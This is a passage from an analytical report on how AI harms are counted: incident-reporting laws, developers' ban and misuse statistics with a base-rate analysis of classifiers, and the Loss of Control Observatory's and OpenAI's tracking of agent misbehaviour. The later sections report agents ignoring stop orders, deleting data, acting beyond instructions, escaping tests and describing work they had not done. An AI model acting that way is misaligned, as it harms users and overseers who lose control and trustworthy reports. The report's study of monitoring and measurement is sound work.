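The duty on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law. A European Commission Q&A gave providers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began. California's law has applied since January 2026, but the state's first summary is not due until 1 January 2027, so there was no official total of reports at the end of 2026. New York's duty had not yet begun, so it had no reports to count.

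The position is less clear for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for these systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

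But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a tracker of new regulation, lists the monitoring and reporting duties as applying from 2 August 2026 to AI in many regulated products. The sources may disagree because these duties are in a different chapter of the Act from most requirements for high-risk systems. If the tracker is right, some manufacturers already have to report; otherwise, Article 73 did not yet bind anyone in December 2026.

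The Commission was also late with its guidance, which Article 73 required by 2 August 2025. It published only a draft that September.

### Could the reports yield a rate?

The American reports alone aren't enough to calculate an incident rate, because the form in each state has no field for the number of conversations or tasks. It contains only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Large developers must also send each state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, but these summaries needn't include any measure of use either.

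In Europe, companies might hold the missing exposure data. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from their use, following a monitoring plan that forms part of the system's technical documentation. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* shows that the Act originally required the Commission to set a common template for these plans by February 2026. But in its Omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted to drop the harmonised plan and give businesses more flexibility. Without a shared format, one maker of recruitment software might count applicants while another counted job advertisements, and nobody could compare their rates. Mengesha and colleagues add that neither Article 72 nor the Code of Practice specifies how to analyse the data companies must collect.

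The totals could also change for reasons unrelated to safety. California may accept reporting under a federal rule in place of its own, even if that rule doesn't require a copy for the state. California's count could then fall because reports had gone to the federal government, while New York would still receive copies. Such a change is plausible, since *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes efforts by the Trump administration to replace the patchwork of state laws with federal legislation. Adding the two states' figures could also count some events twice, because one event may have to be reported in both, and the anonymised summaries give readers little information for identifying duplicates.

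Severe events will probably also be few. Suppose California received one report in its first year and three in its second. Even if exposure, the true incident rate and reporting were the same in both years, three or more of the four incidents would fall in the second year by chance about 31% of the time.

Reporting also depends on companies detecting incidents. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) coded 480 cases from the AI Incident Database dated between 2020 and 2026. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had revealed the rest. The figure probably understates how much companies find, because incidents they discover and fix quietly don't reach public databases. Monitoring caught a larger share in a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, cited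 by Sidhu and colleagues, where people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the others.

Mumtaz and colleagues also found no sign of official reporting in 82.9% of the cases where they thought Article 73 was relevant. This is weak evidence about compliance, because the duty did not yet apply when the incidents happened, many of the companies may have had no connection with the EU, and a news article would rarely mention a confidential filing. They found that 87.5% of internally detected incidents met the Article 72 monitoring standard at least partly, compared with 5.3% of the others. This result is partly circular, because they treated the way an incident was detected as one sign that a company was monitoring its system.

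### How much should companies have to report?

The first argument for narrow reporting triggers is workload. Automated monitors already produce more alerts than staff can easily check, according to Sidhu and colleagues, and a regulator that received every doubtful output would have to check each one again. California's legislators said they wanted to follow the most advanced AI without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

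Another concern is whether companies will report candidly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a law firm's note to companies, warns that reports often lead to regulatory action. European authorities can order measures within seven days, including a product recall. In a borderline case, a provider therefore has an incentive to decide that its system didn't cause the incident. If the duty also covered near misses, companies would have to hand over evidence against themselves even when nobody had been hurt.

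However, a regulator that receives reports only of severe harm learns of problems late. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of "potentially harmful patterns" as an aim of the reporting duty. Patterns are easier to see in many minor failures than in a few deaths, and minor failures can also show that a safeguard is weakening before anyone is seriously injured. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries track near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. New York's office has some room to go further because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

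Most objections to broad reporting concern individual reports that can lead to enforcement, and they apply much less to periodic totals. No company could file a separate report on each of several million harmful conversations, but it could report every quarter how many it had found and how many conversations it had searched. California's rules for self-driving cars already combine a low reporting threshold with yearly mileage figures. A similar rule for chatbots could keep the 24-hour and 15-day deadlines for severe events and collect totals for the rest. Regulators would still have to define a harmful conversation and check how companies searched, since a company could otherwise lower its total by using a less sensitive filter.

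## How do developers measure misuse of their own models?

When a company hosts its own model, every conversation passes through its servers, so it can look for misuse that hurt nobody and never reached the news. It also knows how much people use the model, a figure missing from incident databases and most legally required reports. Yet developers mostly publish totals of banned accounts and descriptions of selected cases. Neither gives the **prevalence** of misuse, the true share of conversations, accounts or tasks that involve it. Developers would struggle to measure the prevalence of rare kinds of misuse even with complete logs, because false alarms can far outnumber real cases.

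### From a flag to a published case

Detection starts with classifiers, programs that sort conversations into suspicious and harmless ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combines automated detection with user reports, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Google says it counters abuse of its Gemini models by using classifiers, building protections into the models and disabling malicious accounts. To detect images of child sexual abuse, developers can also compare uploads with "hashes", or digital fingerprints, of known images.

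A large service produces more flags than its staff can read, and many flagged users have done nothing wrong. Developers therefore also use methods that show patterns without exposing individual conversations. One is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. Without reading any conversations, an analyst might learn that 10,000 of them asked for praise of the same restaurant. That volume would suggest fake reviews, even though a single request would be innocent. The system hides groups that come from too few people, since a rare topic could identify someone, but this also hides rare misuse.

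Investigators then work out which accounts belong together. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China, that were used to write social media comments about data centres and American tariffs. Investigators found the generated text and images in posts on X by accounts that seemed fake. They linked one cluster to another group of X accounts, partly because X accounts from both had quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. The accounts in that other group apparently posted nothing written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI's logs wouldn't have revealed them.

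Developers also follow leads from outside the company. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. Another, in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), started from AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank. After banning the accounts, a developer may share what it learned with the authorities and other companies, and it writes up some of the cases. The number of cases found therefore depends on how hard staff looked and who tipped them off, as well as how much misuse there was.

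### What the published totals count

Anthropic publishes totals every six months on its Transparency Hub. For the latest period, Anthropic (2026) reported almost eight times as many banned accounts as for the previous six months. The last column shows the number of reports Anthropic made to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States.

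| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Reported to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | Not compared here |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 15,079 reports |

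Anthropic gives no reason for the eightfold jump in bans. It doesn't necessarily mean eight times as much misuse, because some bans have other grounds. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only breaches of its Usage Policy. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. Someone who used Claude for homework in an unsupported country could therefore be banned and counted in the total. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic changed what it counts or only how it describes the count.

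The number of banned accounts also doesn't show how many people misused Claude. Some services resell access to Claude through fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic found that a single network had managed more than 20,000 of them. Such networks replace banned accounts with new ones, which may be banned in turn, so faster enforcement could by itself raise the number of bans. Growth in the use of Claude may also explain part of the rise, but the hub doesn't give the number of active accounts needed to calculate a ban rate. For the same reasons, the drop from 1.1 million bans in late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to 690,000 in early 2025 doesn't show that misuse fell by a third.

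Mistaken bans may have become more common. About 3% of appeals succeeded in the second half of 2025, and about 11% in the first half of 2026. Either a larger share of the contested bans were wrong, or Anthropic judged appeals more generously. The 11% rate is a poor estimate of the share of all 11.4 million bans that were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and people running many fake accounts have little reason to.

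The NCMEC column covers one well-defined kind of abuse, but Anthropic's detection methods changed here too. In mid-2025 Anthropic described using only hashes, which find known images. It has since added a classifier for new material, which accounted for 2,018 of the reports in early 2026. The classifier explains some of the increase but not most of it, since hash matching alone led to 12,614 reports, about 20 times the total of 613 a year earlier. (The units differ, but perhaps not by much, since OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content for the first half of 2026.) More users, more uploads or wider scanning could account for the rest.

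OpenAI reports its moderation actions under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, but its page does not give a total of banned accounts. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that removing an item and closing the account behind it count as two actions, and that OpenAI includes warnings in its count of suspensions. The number of actions may therefore be much higher than the number of users involved, some of whom may have received only a warning.

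OpenAI's threat reports use a different unit, the "network", which could be one person with a handful of accounts or an office with hundreds. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks (OpenAI, 2025). CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* noted that when OpenAI exposed operations from Russia and Iran in October 2026, it did not disclose how many accounts they had used. Google says that it disables malicious Gemini accounts but gives no number with that statement. None of these figures is the share of all conversations that classifiers flagged, which would at least relate flagged use to total use.

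### What Anthropic's cases show

The most detailed recent collection of cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a distillation case, involved its more capable Fable or Mythos-class models.

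The clearest change since 2025 is in hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, it had found every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, using AI in the same way. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

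Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. One group that targeted roughly fifty organisations included two undergraduates at a Chinese university. A single French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. Criminals now also steal access to AI. Several groups took API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, and ran further attacks at the customer's expense.

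OpenAI had reported less change eleven months earlier. In October 2025 it wrote that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, without gaining novel offensive capability from its models. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because models improved a great deal in between and the companies were describing different users. But investigators selected the cases behind both conclusions, so the difference between them can't measure how much hacking changed.

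Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found, which affects how to read the claim about most operations. Suppose a developer catches 1,000 hackers, 50 of whom let AI run the attack, and publishes the ten most novel cases. Eight of the ten might come from those 50, so AI would have run 80% of the published attacks but only 5% of those the developer caught. Once such attacks became ordinary, the developer might publish fewer of them even as their number grew.

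The earlier report, Anthropic (2025), was selective in the same way, presenting sophisticated cases that the company's investigators had examined closely. Press coverage then narrowed the selection further. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* took its headline from one of the seven areas in a 154-page document, and CyberScoop led with the claim that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. Anthropic's cases support the narrower conclusion that some individuals now manage operations that, in its judgement, would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One well-documented case is enough to show that this is possible, but estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many users and operations the cases were drawn from.

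A larger dataset has a similar problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts, so the dataset includes only hackers whom Anthropic caught. The company then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk attackers and extended its other detection tools to cover signs of misuse that the analysis had revealed. The highest-risk attackers could therefore make up a larger share of the next 832 banned accounts even if their share of all hackers stayed the same.

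### Why doubled misuse barely shows in the flags

If a developer published the share of conversations its classifier flagged, the meaning of that figure would depend on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. **Sensitivity** is the share of real misuse that it flags, and **specificity** is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% misses one case of misuse in ten and flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. If only 1 conversation in 100,000 involves misuse, nearly all the conversations this classifier flags will be harmless.

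| Per 100,000 conversations | 1 case of misuse | 2 cases of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| False alarms | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All flags | 100.9 | 101.8 |

Of about 101 flagged conversations, roughly one is real misuse. If misuse doubles, total flags rise by only 0.9%, so a chart of flags would look almost flat.

The relationship behind the table is:

flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

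Rearranging it gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, where it is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In one case, the flagged share is 0.00100899. The calculation then gives (0.00100899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00000899 / 0.899 = 0.00001, which is the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

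The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in the false-alarm rate causes a large error in the estimated prevalence. If the true rate were 0.1% but the developer believed it was 0.099%, it would estimate a prevalence of about 2.1 in 100,000, more than double the true figure. If it believed the rate was 0.101%, the estimate would be negative. To measure the false-alarm rate to within about 1% of its value, the developer would have to run the classifier on some 10 million conversations known to be harmless, which would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

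More data doesn't remove this problem. In a billion conversations, a doubling of misuse would add about 9,000 flags, many more than random variation would normally produce. But a rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.101% would add 10,000. Biology students asking more questions about viruses during exam season might be enough to cause that rise.

Using flags alone, a developer can track common misuse, such as spam, far better than rare misuse, such as attempts to make a pathogen. If 1 conversation in 100 were spam, the same classifier would flag about 1% of traffic, and twice as much spam would raise the number of flags by 90%.

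### Reviewing a random sample

The simplest way to use human reviewers is to have them judge a random sample of all conversations, including ones the classifier didn't flag. The share they judge to be misuse estimates its prevalence without relying on the classifier.

Measuring rare misuse by having people read a sample of conversations takes a lot of labor. If 1 conversation in 100,000 involved misuse, a sample of 10 million would contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the prevalence to within about 20% either way. At a minute per conversation, reading the sample would occupy about 90 people for a year. They would be reading the private conversations of millions of people, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. They would also make mistakes, and misjudging only 1 harmless conversation in 10,000 would add 1,000 false cases to the 100 real ones, so someone would have to reread every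 apparent case.

Sampling from the flagged conversations takes far less work. In the example, about one flag in 112 is real, so a sample of 11,200 flags would contain around 100 real cases, and one person could read the sample in about five weeks. The developer could multiply the share of real cases by the total number of flags to estimate how much misuse its classifier caught. If misuse doubled, the total number of flags would barely change, but the next sample of 11,200 would contain nearly 200 real cases instead of around 100.

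This method doesn't count misuse that the classifier misses. In the example, about one in every million unflagged conversations is misuse, so finding even a handful of cases would mean reading millions of conversations. Developers can look more closely at conversations that the classifier almost flagged, where missed cases are more likely, but they will still miss misuse that looks entirely innocent. The level of misuse therefore remains uncertain, though estimates of its growth can still be correct if the classifier misses the same share each time.

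Misuse depends on what the user intends, so even a careful reader can't always recognise it. For example, a locksmith and a burglar may ask the same question. Reviewers therefore need written rules for doubtful cases, and they have to apply the same rules in every period, or a stricter reading will look like an increase in misuse. OpenAI has published prevalence estimates for conversations about suicide, which are usually much easier to recognise from the words alone.

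### Misuse that developers cannot see

Even perfect monitoring of one service would not detect misuse elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer has no logs of that use. OpenAI reported in 2026 that one Chinese strategy for online influence emphasised running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. If a developer's enforcement drove such users to open-weight models, misuse on its own service would fall while total misuse stayed the same.

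Some malicious users spread their work over several services, so each provider sees only part of it, and that part may look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. If two providers each report the same operation, anyone adding up their totals will count it twice. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a collection of published attacks, depends on such disclosures, so it could miss some operations or count others twice.

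Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, gives it a partial view of misuse beyond its own models. Mandiant investigates break-ins at other organisations and may find traces of AI use on a victim's computers whichever model the attacker used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses evidence from both Mandiant and Gemini, and a later tracker from the group also covers misuse of non-Google tools. But victims who never notice a break-in don't call investigators, and traces of AI use can be ambiguous.

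Stolen keys make even a developer's own logs harder to interpret, because the activity appears under the rightful owner's name. Anthropic describes one activist campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, so a count of the accounts involved would have been a count of the theft victims.

Better detection can make misuse appear to rise. If a new classifier catches 90% of misuse where the old one caught 60%, confirmed cases rise by half even though users behave as before. A company that monitors closely may then get worse headlines than a competitor that barely monitors. The developer could correct for this by running both classifiers on the same traffic for a month and publishing both results. Readers would then know how much of the increase came from the new classifier.

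OpenAI warns that its EU figures may not be comparable between services or periods, since products, policies and methods of measurement change. OpenAI and Anthropic present their threat reports mainly as a way to help others recognise attacks. Anthropic says it hopes that other developers will spot similar patterns and that governments will get a clearer view of emerging threats. For that purpose, describing a new technique is more useful than reporting an accurate average, so it makes sense to leave out further examples of common scams.

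OpenAI also rates the impact of influence operations, which the number of accounts doesn't measure. It put the two Chinese campaigns of June 2026 in the lowest category of a scale developed by researchers, because they stayed on one platform and attracted little attention. According to CNA, the Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October received the second-highest rating, with evidence that it had prompted public comments from politicians in several countries. Such ratings need careful checking because the operators also claimed credit in their own reports for events they had nothing to do with.

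None of this lets outsiders check the totals. According to The National (2026), a user on X complained after Anthropic's September report that nobody could verify the company's claims and that the media repeated them without asking questions. The complaint goes too far for individual cases, because Anthropic published technical traces that security firms can look for and pointed out that Microsoft had described one of the same attack methods in July. In one of OpenAI's cases, X suspended fake accounts independently of OpenAI's assessment.

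The complaint is much stronger for ban counts and classifier accuracy, because only the company holds the records. Anthropic's and OpenAI's transparency pages mention no outside audit of their enforcement figures. An auditor could draw a random sample of flags under strict privacy rules, have its own reviewers judge them, and publish the share that were correct, without publishing any conversations or revealing how detection works.

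## How are unwanted actions by AI agents tracked in real use?

Misuse figures leave out cases where the user wanted nothing harmful but the AI system departed from its instructions. These cases matter most with agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. In August 2026, an agent in Australia, without its user's knowledge, removed a stranger from the waiting list for a morning gym class to make room for the user. The agent then wrote an apology but could not put the stranger back on the list.

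This case comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, as reported in Arab 48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory looks for signs of **scheming**, which its researchers define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals (goals that differ from what the user or developer intended). Laboratory experiments had already produced scheming, but critics objected that some of the experiments had encouraged it.

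### From a post on X to an incident

The Observatory found cases between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 using screenshots of conversations with AI systems, or links to them, that users posted on X, formerly Twitter (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026, *Scheming in the wild*).

1. Software collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
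2. A cheap language model discarded posts that seemed unrelated to scheming. Its instructions were to keep doubtful ones, and 183,420 posts remained.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and gave it a score from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
4. Software grouped posts about the same event, and the researchers reviewed every group of three or more. This left 698 separate incidents.

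The last step matters because a single story can spread widely. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about one agent that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails after she had told it to stop. The software also made the opposite mistake when it merged six posts about Claude deleting data, though each described a different event. The researchers call this review manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it, so it is unclear how much of the work people did.

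To score 5, a post must include a transcript or screenshot with clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and scheming must be more plausible than an ordinary explanation. The evidence may still be partial, or the behaviour minor. A post scores 4 if an innocent explanation remains plausible. The model is instructed to exclude or mark down ordinary errors, jokes, advertising, complaints about political bias, and behaviour that the user deliberately provoked, and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt.

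A case can therefore count without being covert or harming anyone. Many of the Observatory's "incidents" are hazards or near misses in the sense used here. Dividing the 698 incidents by the 183,420 conversations also doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because people chose to post those conversations, often after something strange had happened in them.

### How well does the scoring work?

Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scores. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their combined score was 0.77. The model was very consistent when it scored the same posts three times.

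Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the model agreed with the human ratings better than the humans agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the average of two ratings contains less random error than either rating alone and is therefore easier to agree with. The researchers had also used the same 52 posts to choose the best of nine models, and the top score in such a selection is usually due partly to luck.

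The more important limit is that real cases are rare among the posts. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 to 1 post in 1,000, that would add about 180 false reports, a fifth of the 895. A test on 52 posts could not detect an error rate that low.

Such errors could have made the published growth figure too low. The number of posts reaching the scorer grew only 1.7-fold, and false reports would have grown at the same rate if the error rate stayed the same. Removing them would leave about 34 real incidents in the first month and 266 in the last, nearly eightfold growth instead of the published 4.9-fold. The published figure would be too high only if the error rate had risen, which could have happened as people moved from chatbots to agents. A chatbot that misunderstands a request gives a useless answer, while an agent may delete a folder, which looks much more like disobedience.

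The threshold also has a large effect on the total. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, and one, in which an agent attacked a Matplotlib maintainer in a blog post, scored 8. If a slightly stricter scorer had given half of the 5s a 4, the total would have dropped to 440. A change of scorer could therefore distort the trend. This probably didn't happen within these five months, since the researchers chose one model after comparing it with others released as late as March 2026. Publishing the growth of the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more would test whether the trend depends on borderline cases.

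### Was it only more talk about scheming?

The researchers identified 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, or 4.9 times as many. A change this large is very unlikely to be random. But it may reflect people's growing interest in scheming, so the researchers compared the incidents with two other series from X.

| Series | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
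| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
| Posts combining AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |

More discussion seems to explain only part of the increase in incidents. If it explained all of it, the three series should have grown by similar amounts, but the share of filtered posts that contained a credible incident rose from about 0.2% to 0.6%. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts. It showed incidents growing by about 47% a month, or about 27% after adjustment for both kinds of discussion.

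Neither series measures how much work people gave to agents. Anyone who uses AI can complain about it on X, so the number of complaints might barely change even if a much smaller group, programmers, gave agents far more of their work. Agent use was growing during these months. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal agents and the source of several of the best-known cases, came out in November 2025, so it could have added few, if any, cases to the first month's count.

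Suppose that agents carried out 10 million tasks in the first month and 40 million in the last. The Observatory would then have recorded 6.5 incidents per million tasks at the start and 8 at the end, a rise of 23%, compared with 390% for the number of recorded incidents. If users had also become 1.7 times as likely to post about an incident, the true rate per task would have fallen.

| Growth in agent use | Growth in the chance of posting | Implied change in incidents per task |
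|---|---|---|
| None | None | × 4.9 |
| None | × 1.7 | × 2.9 |
| × 4 | None | × 1.2 |
| × 4 | × 1.7 | × 0.7 |

The fourfold growth is an invented figure, and the last row may overcorrect, because some of the extra discussion probably came from the extra users. On these assumptions, the true change would be between a 28% fall and a 23% rise. The posts could therefore be consistent with agents behaving somewhat better, somewhat worse, or about the same.

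Shaffer Shane and colleagues largely accept this. They write that the increase could reflect a greater tendency to scheme, but also more agents, heavier use of each agent or changes in what people report. To estimate the tendency, they would need to know how many times a model could have schemed and didn't, and they can't learn that from posts on X. They still argue that a rise in minor cases can give early warning of serious ones.

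### Who posts, and what they misread

Most cases recorded in 2026 came from software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye (2026). The count includes only cases that a user noticed, thought important and posted publicly. Employees often can't share transcripts because of confidentiality, and patients or pupils may not recognise that anything unusual happened. The researchers therefore believe the true number is almost certainly higher than their count.

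Reporting habits probably also changed during the five months, which would distort the growth figure. Another user who read about the deleted emails might check an agent's actions more closely and post a screenshot they would previously have kept private. The grouping step removes repeated posts about the famous case but keeps the new cases that the publicity brought to light. Comparing incidents with the volume of discussion only partly corrects for this, because a user who posts a detailed log instead of a joke adds an incident without increasing the volume of discussion. The researchers mention better reporting of high-quality evidence as a possible explanation for the growth.

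Some posts may also be staged, since a user can fake a screenshot or crop out the instruction that caused the behaviour. Links to shared chats are much harder to fake, but they don't cover agents that work outside a chat window. The researchers respond by pointing to their strict scoring instructions and comparing the Observatory to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Officials can't confirm every Yellow Card report, but the reports are useful when taken together. The comparison supports using the posts to find new kinds of failure, which others can then investigate. It gives little support for using them to measure growth, because users' enthusiasm for posting can change from month to month.

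Genuine transcripts can be misread too. Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs, after he asked it to clear a cache. This could easily have resulted from a misunderstood instruction. The researchers concede that limited ability may explain most of the severe losses in their collection better than hidden goals do, and they call the line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred".

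An agent's confession is weaker evidence than its actions. In one case, an agent recommended a design that kept it in charge of other systems, then attributed the advice to a "control bias" when the user challenged it. But a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and a model inclined to agree with its user may accept an accusation. The paper gives a similar warning about cases that rest on a model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

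The collection is better evidence that certain behaviour occurs outside the laboratory than of how common it is. It includes agents that ignored orders to stop and agents that reported work they had not done, including one chatbot that described non-existent review queues to a user for months. It includes no cases of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, though agents have little occasion to do this in ordinary use. Most of the harm was small or reversible, with exceptions such as a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business after an internal coding tool deleted an environment.

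### The count after March 2026

The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) based its headline on that increase. But the researchers had already found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. July could still be the highest calendar month, because those 32 days covered parts of February and March. The count had clearly not risen steadily, though, since June must have had only a little over 150 incidents, about half the earlier peak.

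If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month, July would have had about 1,900. The total for 2026 passed 1,600 by the end of August, an average of about 200 a month. The monthly count therefore seems to have fluctuated since March, and comparing July only with an unusually low June makes the trend look steeper than it was. Agent use probably didn't halve in the spring and double in July, so some of these swings may be due to changes in posting, in the models or in the Observatory's method.

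Arab 48 reports that most cases still did little harm, but a growing share fell into the more serious classes, especially for deception and conflict with the user's intentions. This would be more worrying than a rise in the total, because more use alone could raise the total but wouldn't change the share. But the paper's main score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. If the Observatory based the classes on that score, clearer screenshots could raise the share even if the agents behaved as before.

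The OECD's automated monitor then created an entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for the announcement of the July figure, on the grounds that the article described harms that had already happened. A single entry in that monitor can therefore represent 300 events, most of them minor.

Tommy Shaffer Shane, who works on the Observatory, has asked companies to disclose the incidents they detect, including minor ones and near misses. The Observatory also wants the UK government to require companies to monitor and report serious incidents. It wants the government to give authorities emergency powers, which could include temporary limits on some AI services.

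### What developers report about their own agents

A developer can monitor its agents even when their users never post anything, and it knows how many tasks the agents performed. In July 2026, OpenAI described in detail an internal model whose failures had led the company to pause access to it. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and it often kept trying where earlier models would have stopped and asked the user.

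In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the messaging service Slack. The benchmark's instructions, however, asked for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model made one. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI soon closed the submission, but it could not take the information back because other participants had already seen the method. Six later record entries cited the submission.

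OpenAI had relied largely on checks of individual actions, but a series of steps that each look harmless can still lead to an unacceptable result, so it added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the alarm was false. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, and that training them to retain instructions better kept their actions closer to what users wanted. Some apparent disobedience may therefore have resulted from lost instructions, which supports the Observatory's caution about inferring motives.

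OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. This is useful evidence about known failures, but it doesn't show how the monitor would handle failures nobody had noticed. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the replay was not an exact comparison.

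The severity rating also needs a definition. In one case, a model issued a command to end every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. OpenAI rated this action as low-severity. It is trivial if judged by its outcome, but might not be if judged by what could have happened, particularly if the machine had been running someone else's work.

OpenAI doesn't report the number of sessions, the share that the monitor flagged or the rate of unwanted actions per task. It wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. Readers can't judge how reassuring this is without the number of sessions, because no serious cases in 500 sessions would mean far less than none in 500,000. OpenAI has also been adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less often, so a fall in flags could come from the adjustments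 rather than better behaviour.

Detection was still a concern at the end of the year. Agents had broken out of tests and reached real systems that summer, and developers had quickly tightened restrictions on agents. But Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with what AI could do.

A developer could publish much better evidence without revealing any user's work. Suppose it reported that agents ran 200,000 sessions in one quarter, its monitor flagged 2,000 of them, and reviewers confirmed unwanted actions in 400, including 20 serious cases. That would be 2 confirmed cases per 1,000 sessions and 1 serious case per 10,000. The developer would also need to report how many hours the agents worked, because an all-night session offers many more chances for something to go wrong than a ten-minute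 one.

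## How do counts become rates, and how do rates and growth classify a harm?

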